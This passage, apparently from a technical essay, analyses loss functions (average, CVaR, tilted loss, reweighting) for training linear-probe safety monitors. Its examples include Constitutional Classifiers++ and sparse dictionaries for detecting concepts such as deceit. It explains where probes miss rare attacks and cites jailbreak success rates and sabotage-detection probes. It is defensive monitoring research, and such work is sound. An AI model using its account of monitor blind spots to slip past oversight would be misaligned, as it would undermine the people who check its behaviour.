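Safety researchers already use the lemma for more than choosing a single threshold. A 2025 framework by Hua and others, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, applies it to combining several monitors under a limited budget.

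### Calibration, and a probe that knows nothing

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 10% of the inputs with a score of 0.10 are harmful. A developer who sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms needs calibration. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the right policy is to flag any input whose probability of harm is above 1 in 501, and the developer can apply that policy only if the scores are probabilities. A developer who instead adjusts the threshold until 1% of harmless validation cases set off an alarm needs only a good ranking of inputs by how likely they are to be harmful.

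Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A monitor that gives every input the same score, equal to the overall share of harmful cases, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. Refinement error measures how uncertain the label remains once the score is known. For a proper scoring rule, average loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so minimizing it takes both into account.

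This holds for the data the developer trains on. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on mostly real ones, where the probes were imperfectly calibrated. To find the uncertain cases worth sending to a larger model, they therefore looked for scores near the median instead of near 0.5.

Tail losses give up calibration even on the training data. Suppose a probe's activations carry no information about harm, so it must give every example the same score, and 10% of the training examples are harmful. Minimizing average log loss sets that score to 0.10. Under CVaR of the worst tenth, the harmful examples then fill the tail, each with a loss of 2.30. Raising the score reduces their loss until the score reaches 0.50, where every example has a loss of 0.69. Above 0.50, the harmless examples have the larger loss and fill the tail instead. Minimizing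 CVaR therefore sets the score to 0.50, although only 10% of examples are harmful. For any uninformative probe with a minority of harmful examples, the CVaR score is the harmful share divided by the tail share, up to a limit of 0.50.

A constant score can't rank texts, so in this example the effect harms only calibration. It can also destroy a useful ranking. Suppose 20% of the texts are of a suspicious kind and 30% of those are harmful, while the other 80% are ordinary and 5% of those are harmful. Harmful texts again make up 10% of the total. If a probe can tell the two kinds apart, minimizing average log loss gives them scores of 0.30 and 0.05. Minimizing CVaR of the worst tenth gives both kinds 0.50, which removes the ranking. If neither score is above 0.50, the harmful texts, a tenth of the data, all have losses of at least 0.69. If either score is above 0.50, the harmless texts of that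 kind have losses above 0.69, and they make up more than a tenth of the data. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 0.69, and only a score of 0.50 for both kinds achieves it.

When training minimizes loss on the worst tenth of examples, every ambiguous input ends up with a score of 0.50 if even the best possible classifier would get more than 5% of all examples wrong. On cleaner data, this happens only with a smaller tail, such as the worst 1% when the best possible error is slightly above 0.5%.

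### A decomposition of CVaR

Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, worked out what CVaR does to calibration in general. At level α,

CVaR = average loss + α × (mean loss in the tail − mean loss outside it).

For monitor A in the earlier sections, this is 0.29 + 0.9 × (2.00 − 0.10) = 2.00. They then split each of the three means into a calibration term and a refinement term. The terms for the tail have a plus sign and those for the rest a minus sign, so they concluded that CVaR improves calibration and refinement in the tail at the expense of everything else. They added that the average calibration and refinement errors "would only get better".

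The uninformative probe is a counterexample, because its score matches the frequency of harm exactly under average log loss but differs from it by 0.40 under CVaR. The difference comes from the tail terms. The six terms add up only if calibration in the tail means agreement with the frequency of harm within the tail. At a score of 0.10, the tail consists entirely of harmful examples, so better calibration there means a score closer to 1. But an operator who reads the score as a probability wants it to match the frequency of harm among all inputs with that score, not just those in the tail.

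Their simulation did go the way they expected. They generated 5,000 patients, 20% of them with a disease, and trained a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe. Training with CVaR instead of the average reduced calibration error from 6.44% to 3.67% overall and from 21.08% to 7.53% among patients with the disease. It also improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95.

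Two features of the set-up account for much of the difference from the worked case. First, the "tail" was the worst 70% of losses, so even an uninformative model's prediction would rise only from 0.20 to 0.29. Second, a linear score did not suit the data. Healthy patients' values clustered around 1, while sick patients' values centred on 0 with long tails in both directions, and a linear score cannot separate a cluster that has sick patients on every side. The result is evidence that a tail loss can help a misspecified model. The figure for sick patients is weaker evidence about calibration, because a model can be well calibrated across all patients without being calibrated in a group selected by outcome.

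### When a linear probe has to give something up

The Neyman-Pearson argument assumes that the classifier can give every kind of input its own score, which a linear probe often cannot do. Suppose a probe reads two features of a text: whether it contains exploit code and whether it claims authorization for security testing. Ordinary text has neither, and genuine security work has both. The common attack has code without a claim of authorization, and a rare attack has a false claim without code. A linear probe adds a fixed amount to the logit for each feature, so the logits of the two attacks must have the same sum as those of the two harmless kinds, and the probe therefore cannot rank both attacks above both harmless kinds. The table shows the scores that minimize average log loss, first on the data as they are and then with the rare attack counted ten times.

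| Kind of text | Share of data | Score, plain average | Score, rare attack counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless | 80% | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| Security work, harmless | 10% | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Common attack | 9% | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Rare attack | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.34 |

The probe trained on the plain average gives the rare attack the lowest score of all. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms, but it cannot catch the rest unless it flags everything. The reweighted probe can catch every attack at a threshold of 0.2, but it also flags all security work, which is 11% of harmless text. It cannot catch any attack without flagging that work. Changing the threshold cannot make one probe behave like the other, so the developer has to choose between them in training. A probe with a third feature for "code and authorization together" would make this choice unnecessary.

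*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) describes the same problem for a straight line fitted to curved data. The line "must make errors somewhere", and the weights on the examples determine where.

### Reweighting a classifier that fits everything

No such choice arises when a classifier can fit all its training data, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights then hardly matter. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. They took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. By comparison, 78%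 of runs agreed when the weighting was the same and only the random starting point differed. Even when they gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, weighting made little difference, because the networks fitted those labels too.

The shape of cross-entropy explains this. When a classifier gets an example right by a wide margin of m logits, the loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying that loss by 256 gives exp(−(m − 5.5)), which has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5 logits. Once a linear probe separates the training data, scaling up the probe's parameters reduces every loss further, so the margins grow without limit and the fixed 5.5 becomes negligible. The probe's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest minimum margin of any linear probe of its size and depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this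 behaviour theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The maximum-margin classifier also has the smallest worst-case loss of any linear probe of its size. On separable data, a developer who minimizes average loss for long enough therefore approaches the same direction as one who minimizes the maximum loss.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to example weights that change during training, as in Group DRO. In the proof for a linear model with squared loss, each training step adds multiples of the examples' activation vectors to the probe's parameters. If those vectors are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits every label exactly, so any weighting scheme that brings the training loss to zero must end there. In a demonstration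 with six images of handwritten digits, plain averaging, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same model.

For cross-entropy, their theorem requires every example to keep some weight. Plain CVaR doesn't meet this condition because it gives no weight to examples outside the tail. Zhai (2025) explains in *Contextures* that the solution depends on which examples are in the training set, so dropping some can change the solution.

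Three changes to training restore the influence of the weights:

- **Regularization**, in the form of a penalty on large probe weights, stops the margins from growing. Zhai and colleagues proved that it must be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably. In the six-image demonstration, a penalty of 0.1 left the three methods in agreement, while a penalty of 10 separated them and kept the training loss above zero. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a given weight then depends on an unrelated setting.
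- **Early stopping** ends training while the weights still matter. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the plain average, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all four at a similar pace and had balanced results by step 70.
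- **A loss with a heavier tail** than cross-entropy also works. If the loss shrinks like a power of the margin, a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it, and growing margins don't cancel a rescaling. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that the final linear classifier then depends on the weights.

### Where real probes fall

The probes of McKenzie and colleagues read activations with 8,192 numbers per token. A linear probe that reads one such vector per text can fit any labels on up to 8,192 examples if their activations are linearly independent. For a developer with a few hundred labelled attacks and a similar number of harmless texts, example weights will therefore probably lose their effect as training continues, unless training stops early or the penalty on the probe's weights is strong. McKenzie and colleagues adapted probes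 to new settings with between 32 and 256 examples, but they stopped training early and used AdamW, an optimizer with a built-in option for shrinking the probe's weights.

Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little compute had far more data, about 70,000 prompts split evenly between harmful and harmless. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probes on cross-entropy summed over the whole set, as Kramár and colleagues later did for Gemini. They made only one pass through the data, which is a form of very early stopping, so a different weighting could well have produced a different probe. They accounted for the rarity of harmful prompts only in evaluation, where they measured the share of harmful prompts caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. McKenzie and colleagues likewise reported detection at a 1% false positive rate. Training probes on average loss and then setting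 a strict threshold is thus common, but that isn't evidence that it works better than training on a tail loss.

Better evidence comes from probes with too many training examples to fit them all. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies retraining a network's last linear layer, which is mathematically equivalent to training a linear probe. It shows that weighting still works in this setting, and derives the weight that equalizes the error rates of a common and a rare class under squared loss. In one case, there are five training examples per dimension, the rare class makes up 20% of the data, and the classes are two bell-shaped clouds of points with centres four standard deviations apart. The usual weight on the rare class would be 4, the ratio of the class sizes, but the paper's formula gives 7.

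Their equations also allow a comparison between weighting and moving the threshold. In this example, the unweighted classifier misclassifies 9.4% of the rare class and 1.7% of the common class. A weight of 7 brings both error rates to 5.5%, while training without weights and moving the threshold until the rates are equal brings both to 4.2%. Weighting does worse because it makes the classifier depend more on a few rare examples, and therefore on their noise. Unlike moving the threshold, weighting also can't equalize the error rates when there are too few examples. If the rare class makes up 1% of the data, weighting needs more than 50 examples per dimension. However, only a few dimensions may matter. In their image experiments, two or three accounted for 99% of the variation in the last layer.

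The likelihood ratio between two such clouds depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear classifier has the right form and the Neyman-Pearson argument applies almost exactly. The probe for exploit code and authorization had the wrong form, so changing its threshold could not replace weighting. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the scores of each known kind of attack with those of harmless validation data. If one kind of attack scores below most harmless text, lowering the threshold enough to catch it will cause too many false alarms.

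## The case for minimizing tail loss

The reweighted probe in the previous section caught the rare attack only because the developer knew to count it ten times. Developers often don't know in advance which attack their monitor will miss. They don't need to know this to use a tail loss, which gives extra weight to whichever examples the monitor currently gets most wrong.

The table shows the scores that minimize three objectives for the same kind of probe on the same data.

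| Kind of text | Share of data | Average loss | CVaR, worst tenth | Tilted loss, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless | 80% | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Security work, harmless | 10% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Common attack | 9% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Rare attack | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Tilted loss at t = 2 raises the rare attack's score just above that of ordinary text. With a threshold of 0.19, the probe catches every attack but also flags all the security work, which is 11% of harmless text. The reweighted probe also catches every attack and flags the same harmless text. The result depends on t, since at t = 1 the rare attack still scores lowest, at 0.098 compared with 0.103 for ordinary text.

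CVaR does not help here. With a tail of 10%, it raises the rare attack's score from 0.0002 to 0.08, which is still the lowest of the four. With a tail of 4% or less, all four scores become 0.50, and no tail size puts the rare attack above ordinary text. Reducing a loss that is already outside the tail does not lower CVaR, so ordinary text keeps the same score as security work, although the probe could easily separate them.

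The better argument for CVaR is that attackers repeat what works, so the kind of case that a monitor misses is likely to become more common. Monitor A from the first section has an average loss of 0.29, with one bad example in ten. If such cases grow to half of the traffic, its average loss rises to 1.05, while monitor B's stays at 0.40. The CVaR of the worst tenth is an upper limit on the average loss after such a shift, provided that no example becomes more than ten times as common (see the section on the axioms).

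CVaR also limits the influence of any single example. In a data set of 10,000, each example in the worst 5% has 0.2% of the weight, however large its loss. Tilted loss has no such limit, because it weights each example in proportion to exp(t × loss). With cross-entropy, this is 1/p^t, where p is the probability that the monitor gave to the right answer. If a monitor gives one attack a score of 0.0001 and classifies the other 9,999 examples almost perfectly, that attack has half of the total weight at t = 1, but only 1% at t = 0.5. Tilted loss is therefore a compromise between average and worst-case loss only if t is small enough for the losses that occur.

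### Ambiguous examples in the tail

The previous section showed that a tail loss can push the score of every ambiguous input to 0.50. One remedy is to subtract the lowest attainable loss from each example's loss. Decision theorists call the difference regret.

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between minimizing the worst travel times and minimizing the worst regrets with two routes. The first always takes 30 minutes. The second takes 40 minutes, except on one day in ten, when a tunnel is open and the trip takes 5. The first route is better on the worst tenth of travel times, at 30 minutes against 40. But the second is better on the worst tenth of regrets, because it is never more than 10 minutes slower than the first, while the first is 25 minutes slower whenever the tunnel is open.

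A monitor's developer rarely knows the lowest attainable loss, except when training a probe on a larger classifier's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If the larger classifier gives a text a 30% chance of being harmful, the probe's cross-entropy is lowest when it scores the text 0.30, where the loss is 0.61. Subtracting 0.61 from the loss leaves a regret of zero at that score, so the text drops out of the tail without its score moving to 0.50. The correction is only as accurate as the larger classifier, and an attack that both models miss will have a low regret.

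### One training step

The CVaR formula in the first section, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000, makes CVaR practical to train on. Training adjusts c and the monitor's parameters together to reduce the expression

c + (1/(1 − α)) × the mean of max(ℓᵢ − c, 0).

The auxiliary threshold c is a cutoff on losses, unlike the alarm threshold, which is a cutoff on scores. Its best value is the VaR. On a batch of n examples, one step works as follows:

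1. Compute the losses with the current parameters.
2. Find the examples whose losses are above c, and call their share of the batch a.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce those losses, giving each a weight of 1/((1 − α)n). The other examples send no gradient, because max(ℓᵢ − c, 0) stays at zero when their losses change slightly.
4. Adjust c against its own slope, 1 − a/(1 − α). If too many losses are above c, it rises, and if too few are, it falls.

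For tilted loss, the familiar weights proportional to exp(t × loss) replace the second and third steps, so every example sends some gradient.

Suppose a batch contains one attack and four harmless texts, and training adjusts only the probe's bias, the constant added to every logit. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the score minus the label, so an attack with a score of 0.20 pulls the bias up by 0.80, and a harmless text with a score of 0.40 pulls it down by 0.40. The CVaR column uses the worst 40% of losses and a current cutoff of 0.45.

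| Example | Loss | Pull on the bias | Weight, average | Weight, CVaR | Weight, tilted, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, score 0.20 | 1.61 | +0.80 | 20% | 50% | 48% |
| Harmless, score 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.40 | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Harmless, score 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.30 | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| Harmless, score 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 20% | 0% | 12% |
| Harmless, score 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 20% | 0% | 11% |
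| Weighted total | | | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.24 |

With a step size of 1, average loss lowers the score of the missed attack from 0.200 to 0.194, while CVaR raises it to 0.234 and tilted loss raises it to 0.242. Changing the bias moves all the logits equally, so it can't change their order. Changing the probe's other parameters can. Their updates follow the same rule, except that each pull is multiplied by the activation that the parameter applies to.

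The cutoff doesn't change in this step because exactly 40% of the losses are above it. If the cutoff had been 0.60, only the attack's loss would have been above it. The slope would then have been 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 would have lowered the cutoff to 0.55.

A developer can also combine the two methods. Mandi and colleagues add an entropy term to CVaR, so that examples with larger losses get more weight but the rest still contribute. In their experiments on routing, portfolios and scheduling, the combination greatly reduced the worst regrets when some options had much heavier tails than others.

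### Why small batches understate the tail

Many developers would skip the running cutoff and average the worst few losses in each batch, which underestimates CVaR on average. In a large data set where 10% of the losses are 2.0 and the rest are 0.10, the same proportions as for monitor A, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 2.0. But in a random batch of ten, the worst tenth is a single example, and 35% of such batches contain no loss of 2.0, so the estimates average 1.34. With batches of 100, they average 1.77.

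When a batch has one example, its only loss is also its worst, so the estimates average 0.29, the same as the average loss. A developer who trains on the worst share of each small batch is therefore minimizing something between CVaR and the average loss, and the batch size affects how close it is to each.

The bias arises because each batch sets its own cutoff to minimize its own result. The average of these minimums can't be higher than the lowest average that one shared cutoff could give. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, describe the problem as using the same examples both to set the cutoff and to supply the gradient, so they tested a single cutoff that carries over from batch to batch.

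A shared cutoff of 0.10 removes the bias in the example. For a batch of ten, the formula then gives 0.10 plus 1.9 for each bad example, so the estimates are 0.10, 2.0, 3.9 and so on, with an average of 2.0. But individual estimates vary more, and the cutoff can lag behind the losses as they fall during training.

Tilted loss has a similar but often milder bias, which comes from taking the logarithm of each batch's mean separately. On the same data at t = 1, the true value is 0.55, while estimates from batches of ten average 0.49. The weights are also biased because they add up to 1 in every batch, which gives a batch with no bad examples as much influence as a batch full of them. Dividing by a running average of exp(t × loss) over many batches reduces this effect.

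Small tails also make training inefficient. With a 5% tail and a batch of 64, only about three examples contribute to the gradient. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes AdaCVaR, a 2020 method that draws batches mainly from the training examples with the highest losses. It keeps a weight for each example, updates the weights as new losses are computed, and minimizes plain average cross-entropy on each batch.

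Another solution is to avoid small batches. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) sets the cutoff and estimates CVaR from the complete sample of losses at every step. A probe is small enough for this if its developer can store the activations. But Cunningham and colleagues found that moving stored activations in and out of memory took far longer than recomputing them, and recomputing them would mean running the language model over the whole data set at every step.

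### The loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

Among deployed systems, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic presented in January 2026, has the training objective closest to these. The system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe must score an exchange token by token while the model is still generating its response, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training to handle this mismatch.

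The first is smoothing. During training, the probe averages its logits over the latest 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have −3, the smoothed logit is −2.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.10. A single odd word therefore can't easily set off an alarm. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

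The second change is a softmax-weighted loss:

loss = Σ wₜ × cross-entropyₜ, with wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ).

Here zₜ is the smoothed logit at token t, and the sums run over the tokens of one exchange. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, determines how sharply the weights favour high scores.

As the first section noted, weights that favour high scores have opposite effects on harmless and harmful text. On a harmless exchange, a token's cross-entropy is ℓ = log(1 + exp(z)), so exp(z) = exp(ℓ) − 1. At a temperature of 1, each token's weight is therefore proportional to exp(ℓ) − 1, which is almost the weight that tilted loss gives at t = 1. The main difference is that the formula gives almost no weight to tokens with very small losses.

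On a harmful exchange, ℓ = log(1 + exp(−z)), so exp(z) = 1/(exp(ℓ) − 1). The weight now falls as the loss rises. For large losses it is close to exp(−ℓ), which is the weighting of tilted loss with t = −1.

For the first section's three tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weights are 1%, 3% and 96%.

| Label of the exchange | Losses at the three tokens | Plain average | Softmax-weighted loss |
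|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.11, 0.22, 2.30 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| Harmful | 2.30, 1.61, 0.11 | 1.34 | 0.17 |

The loss thus emphasizes the tail in harmless exchanges but puts little weight on where the evidence appears in harmful ones. It still penalizes missing a harmful exchange altogether. For example, three scores of 0.1 on a harmful exchange give a loss of 2.30.

This leniency helps when each label covers a whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Plain cross-entropy would push the opening's scores towards 0.5, because each of its tokens appears once with each label. Softmax weighting gives little weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmless, so the probe can keep their scores low until the harm appears.

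The lower the temperature, the closer the loss is to cross-entropy at the highest-scoring token alone. Alfano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which the 0.9 token in the example gets nearly all the weight. They also treated the weights as constants when computing gradients. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss on a harmless exchange by *raising* the scores of its lowest-scoring tokens, which would take weight away from the highest-scoring one.

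### What the ablation and deployment tested

To test the two changes, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes without one or both of them and ran them on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information. They set every probe to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Attacks got through most often when the probe had neither change and least often when it had both. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the full probe, which reads all the model's layers.

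They also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange. This loss did worse than softmax weighting with smoothing. Its gradients pass only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training difficult. A version that moved gradually from the plain scores to the maximum also did worse. Windows of around 16 tokens gave the best results, and much smaller or larger ones did worse. At the token level, intermediate choices beat both extremes, at least for one language model and a fixed set of recorded attacks.

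The production figures describe the whole system, so they are weaker evidence about the loss. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's logit with that of a fine-tuned language model. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated. An earlier system with language models at both stages had refused less traffic, 0.036%, but it used eight times as much compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model it protects.

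Softmax weighting may still concentrate too much on a few tokens. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes of this kind raised false alarms when harmless expert discussions contained sensitive terms. They averaged the eight highest smoothed logits in an exchange and computed one cross-entropy from that average. On a harmless exchange, this is close to training on the CVaR of the scores. The tail is very small, since their weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens.

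On chemical-weapons data, a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.0% for one language model, from 73.5% to 75.5% for another and from 76.4% to 77.6% for a third. The first gain is smaller than the 2.8-point standard deviation of the new method's results. Eight high-scoring windows may also reflect only one extreme token, which can raise the scores of 16 windows at once because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens.

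He and colleagues improved the results slightly further by adding a penalty for uneven scores on harmless exchanges only. The gain disappeared when they also applied the penalty to harmful exchanges, where evidence of harm can legitimately appear in separate places. This fits the asymmetry in the softmax-weighted loss.

None of these experiments shows that CVaR or tilted loss over examples works. The weights in the softmax-weighted loss add up to 1 within each exchange, so an exchange that the probe misses completely gets no more weight than one it catches easily.

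### Evidence on tail loss over examples

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a safety classifier or probe with CVaR or tilted loss over examples. Ordinary cross-entropy remains the standard. For instance, *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) used it to train all its probes for detecting sabotage by language models, with one logit per transcript.

The most closely related work, *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025), trains "risk-aware" linear probes. Their loss combines smoothed versions of the false positive and false negative rates, which count each error in proportion to the probability the probe gave to the wrong answer. This loss puts less emphasis on the tail than cross-entropy does, because the most confident mistakes have little effect on training. If a probe gives an attack a score of 0.01, the slope with respect to the logit has a size of 0.99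 for cross-entropy but only 0.0099 for the smoothed error.

Wolf and colleagues tested CVaR and tilted loss directly, but they were training language models to behave consistently rather than training monitors. For each harmful or harmless prompt, they created eight variants and applied the tail loss to the differences in the model's behaviour across them. Averaging over all the variants gave an attack success rate of 2%. Training on the worst quarter gave 1%, 2% or 3%, depending on the random seed, so the tail loss had no detectable effect on robustness. It saved computation, because only three of the nine versions of each prompt (the original and its eight variants) needed a gradient.

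They then compared four tail losses, adjusted so that their weights were about equally concentrated. One kind of attack that was absent from training succeeded 17% of the time when each prompt set its own cutoff, 3% with a running cutoff and 8% with tilted loss. Another succeeded 16% of the time with tilted loss, and 23% and 24% with the other two. The running cutoff had the lowest attack success rate in five of eight tests, and per-prompt cutoffs had the lowest in none. These results agree with the theory of small-sample bias, but each loss had only one training run.

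A developer can also leave the training loss alone and control the tail after training. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust a system during use to keep its CVaR near a target. It demonstrates the method on toxic output from language models and proves that the observed CVaR approaches the target over time, even if an adversary keeps changing the data. Because the method adjusts a threshold, it doesn't change how a probe ranks inputs.

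Testing CVaR and tilted loss on probes would not take much compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that linear probes are computationally light enough to train several variants at once on the same freshly computed activations. A developer could train probes with average, CVaR and tilted loss in a single run and compare how many attacks of each kind they catch at the same false positive rate.

Image classifiers provide more evidence, though in these studies the tail is the worst share of small random changes to each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained on the CVaR of the loss over such changes. Narrowing the tail improved accuracy on deliberately altered images and reduced it on ordinary ones, as expected of a compromise between average and maximum loss. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 229 models, is less favourable to minimizing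 tail loss. In most cases, training on the worst change an attack algorithm could find gave better protection than training on random changes, even when the test changes were also random. The methods based on random changes, including CVaR, kept higher accuracy on unaltered images and had a smaller gap between training and test results.

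## Tail loss in training sparse dictionaries

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained sparse dictionaries on a tail loss over examples, though nobody seems to have trained a probe that way. They wanted directions for rare concepts, which dictionaries trained on average loss often lack. A developer can't use a dictionary to detect deceit if none of its directions responds to deceit.

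Very large dictionaries have the same gap. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared in 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) describe dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found directions for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections.

### Which concepts get a direction

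A dictionary has a fixed number of directions, so there may not be one for every concept. If no direction can represent a concept, the squared error on each token where it appears is the square of its strength. Giving it a direction therefore lowers the average squared error by its strength squared times the share of tokens that contain it.

Suppose three concepts never appear together, and the dictionary has one spare direction. A common topic appears on 10% of tokens with a strength of 1. An odd text format appears on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 3, and deceit on another 0.1% with a strength of 0.5. The table shows the error for each use of the direction, excluding the sparsity penalty.

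| Direction given to | Average | CVaR, worst 0.5% | Tilted loss, t = 1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common topic | 0.009 | 1.85 | 2.21 | 9.00 |
| Odd format | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Deceit | 0.109 | 2.60 | 2.23 | 9.00 |

The average is lowest if the direction goes to the common topic, and the other three measures are lowest if it goes to the odd format. None is lowest if it goes to deceit. The tail here consists of tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly, and these need not be dangerous. Training uses no labels of harm, so a tail loss helps the dictionary represent a dangerous concept only if leaving that concept out causes a large reconstruction error.

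The sparsity penalty makes weak concepts even less likely to get a direction. On a token where a concept has strength s, the loss is lowest when the direction's strength is s − λ/2. This reduces the loss by (s − λ/2)², compared with s² without the penalty. If s is λ/2 or less, using the direction doesn't reduce the loss. At λ = 1, this is true of deceit on every token in the example, so no risk measure can make a direction for deceit reduce the loss.

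Templeton and colleagues, cited by Muhamed and colleagues, observed that a concept seen once in a billion tokens may require a dictionary of a billion directions. If concepts are about equally strong, training on average loss assigns directions to the most frequent ones first. If a concept's frequency is also roughly one divided by its rank, a once-in-a-billion concept ranks about billionth, so the dictionary needs about a billion directions to include it.

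A rare concept is also slow to learn, even when the dictionary has a free direction for it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over tokens makes the updates to a direction proportional to how often its concept appears. With plain gradient descent, a concept that appears on one token in a million takes 10,000 times as long to learn as one that appears on one token in a hundred. In the paper's simplified analysis, Adam, the optimizer used for many dictionaries, reduces that ratio to its square root, 100, at best. The training data may run out before the dictionary learns the concept. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens, in which a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur only four to eight times.

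### Tilted dictionaries for children's stories

Muhamed and colleagues applied the tilted loss to the examples in each training batch. They tilted the whole loss, including the sparsity penalty, so an activation that takes many directions to describe also gets extra weight. They mainly used tilts of t = 500 and t = 10⁹. The larger tilt in practice means training on the largest loss in the batch, because a loss that exceeds another by a hundred-millionth gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight.

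They first tried this on TinyStories-1M, a language model with one million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They trained two dictionaries of 64 directions on activations from its seventh layer, one with average loss and one with a tilt of 10⁹, and compared them when each used about 16 directions per token. The batch size was 64, and the largest of 64 randomly drawn losses is in the worst 5% of the data about 96% of the time, so even this extreme tilt was closer to a tail loss than to the maximum over the whole data set.

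The tilted dictionary had a lower maximum error and a slightly higher average error than the other dictionary. On rare tokens, its errors were smaller and varied less. Its directions also differed more from one another. The researchers needed 40 principal components (the independent axes along which the directions vary most) to account for this variation, compared with 21 for the other dictionary. They took this as a sign that the tilted dictionary covered more concepts. But random directions would also be spread out, so the lower errors on rare tokens are better evidence of that.

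Tilting produced both broader and narrower directions. One responded to simple children's narratives in general, and another responded only to the word "an" where a story introduces something new. Muhamed and colleagues suggest labelling the directions that respond to rare concepts and investigating whenever one is strongly active, but they didn't test this on dangerous behaviour.

### Tilted dictionaries for physics and toxic text

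For a larger test, the team took an existing dictionary of 16,384 directions for Gemma-2b, a Google language model, and continued its training on text about physics. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large collection of web pages. They trained one version on this text with average loss and others with tilted loss. They also continued training a baseline version on the full collection with average loss.

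The concepts each direction covered were judged from the ten tokens it most strongly promotes in the model's output. Selecting data increased the share of rare physics tokens on these lists. Tilting shifted coverage further towards rare tokens, and the higher tilt shifted it more. On toxic text, tilts of 500 and 10⁹ gave the same result. However, the comparison of tilts scales each dictionary's total coverage to 100%, so a tilted dictionary could have a larger share of its coverage among rare tokens even if it covered fewer tokens overall.

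The tilted directions were easier to describe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each direction from ten texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which of ten new texts would activate it. Its predictions were more accurate for the tilted dictionary than for either of the others. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to broader directions, which they say improve recall but reduce precision. A broad direction can detect more cases of a concept, but strengthening or suppressing it also affects related concepts, so it gives less fine-grained control over the model.

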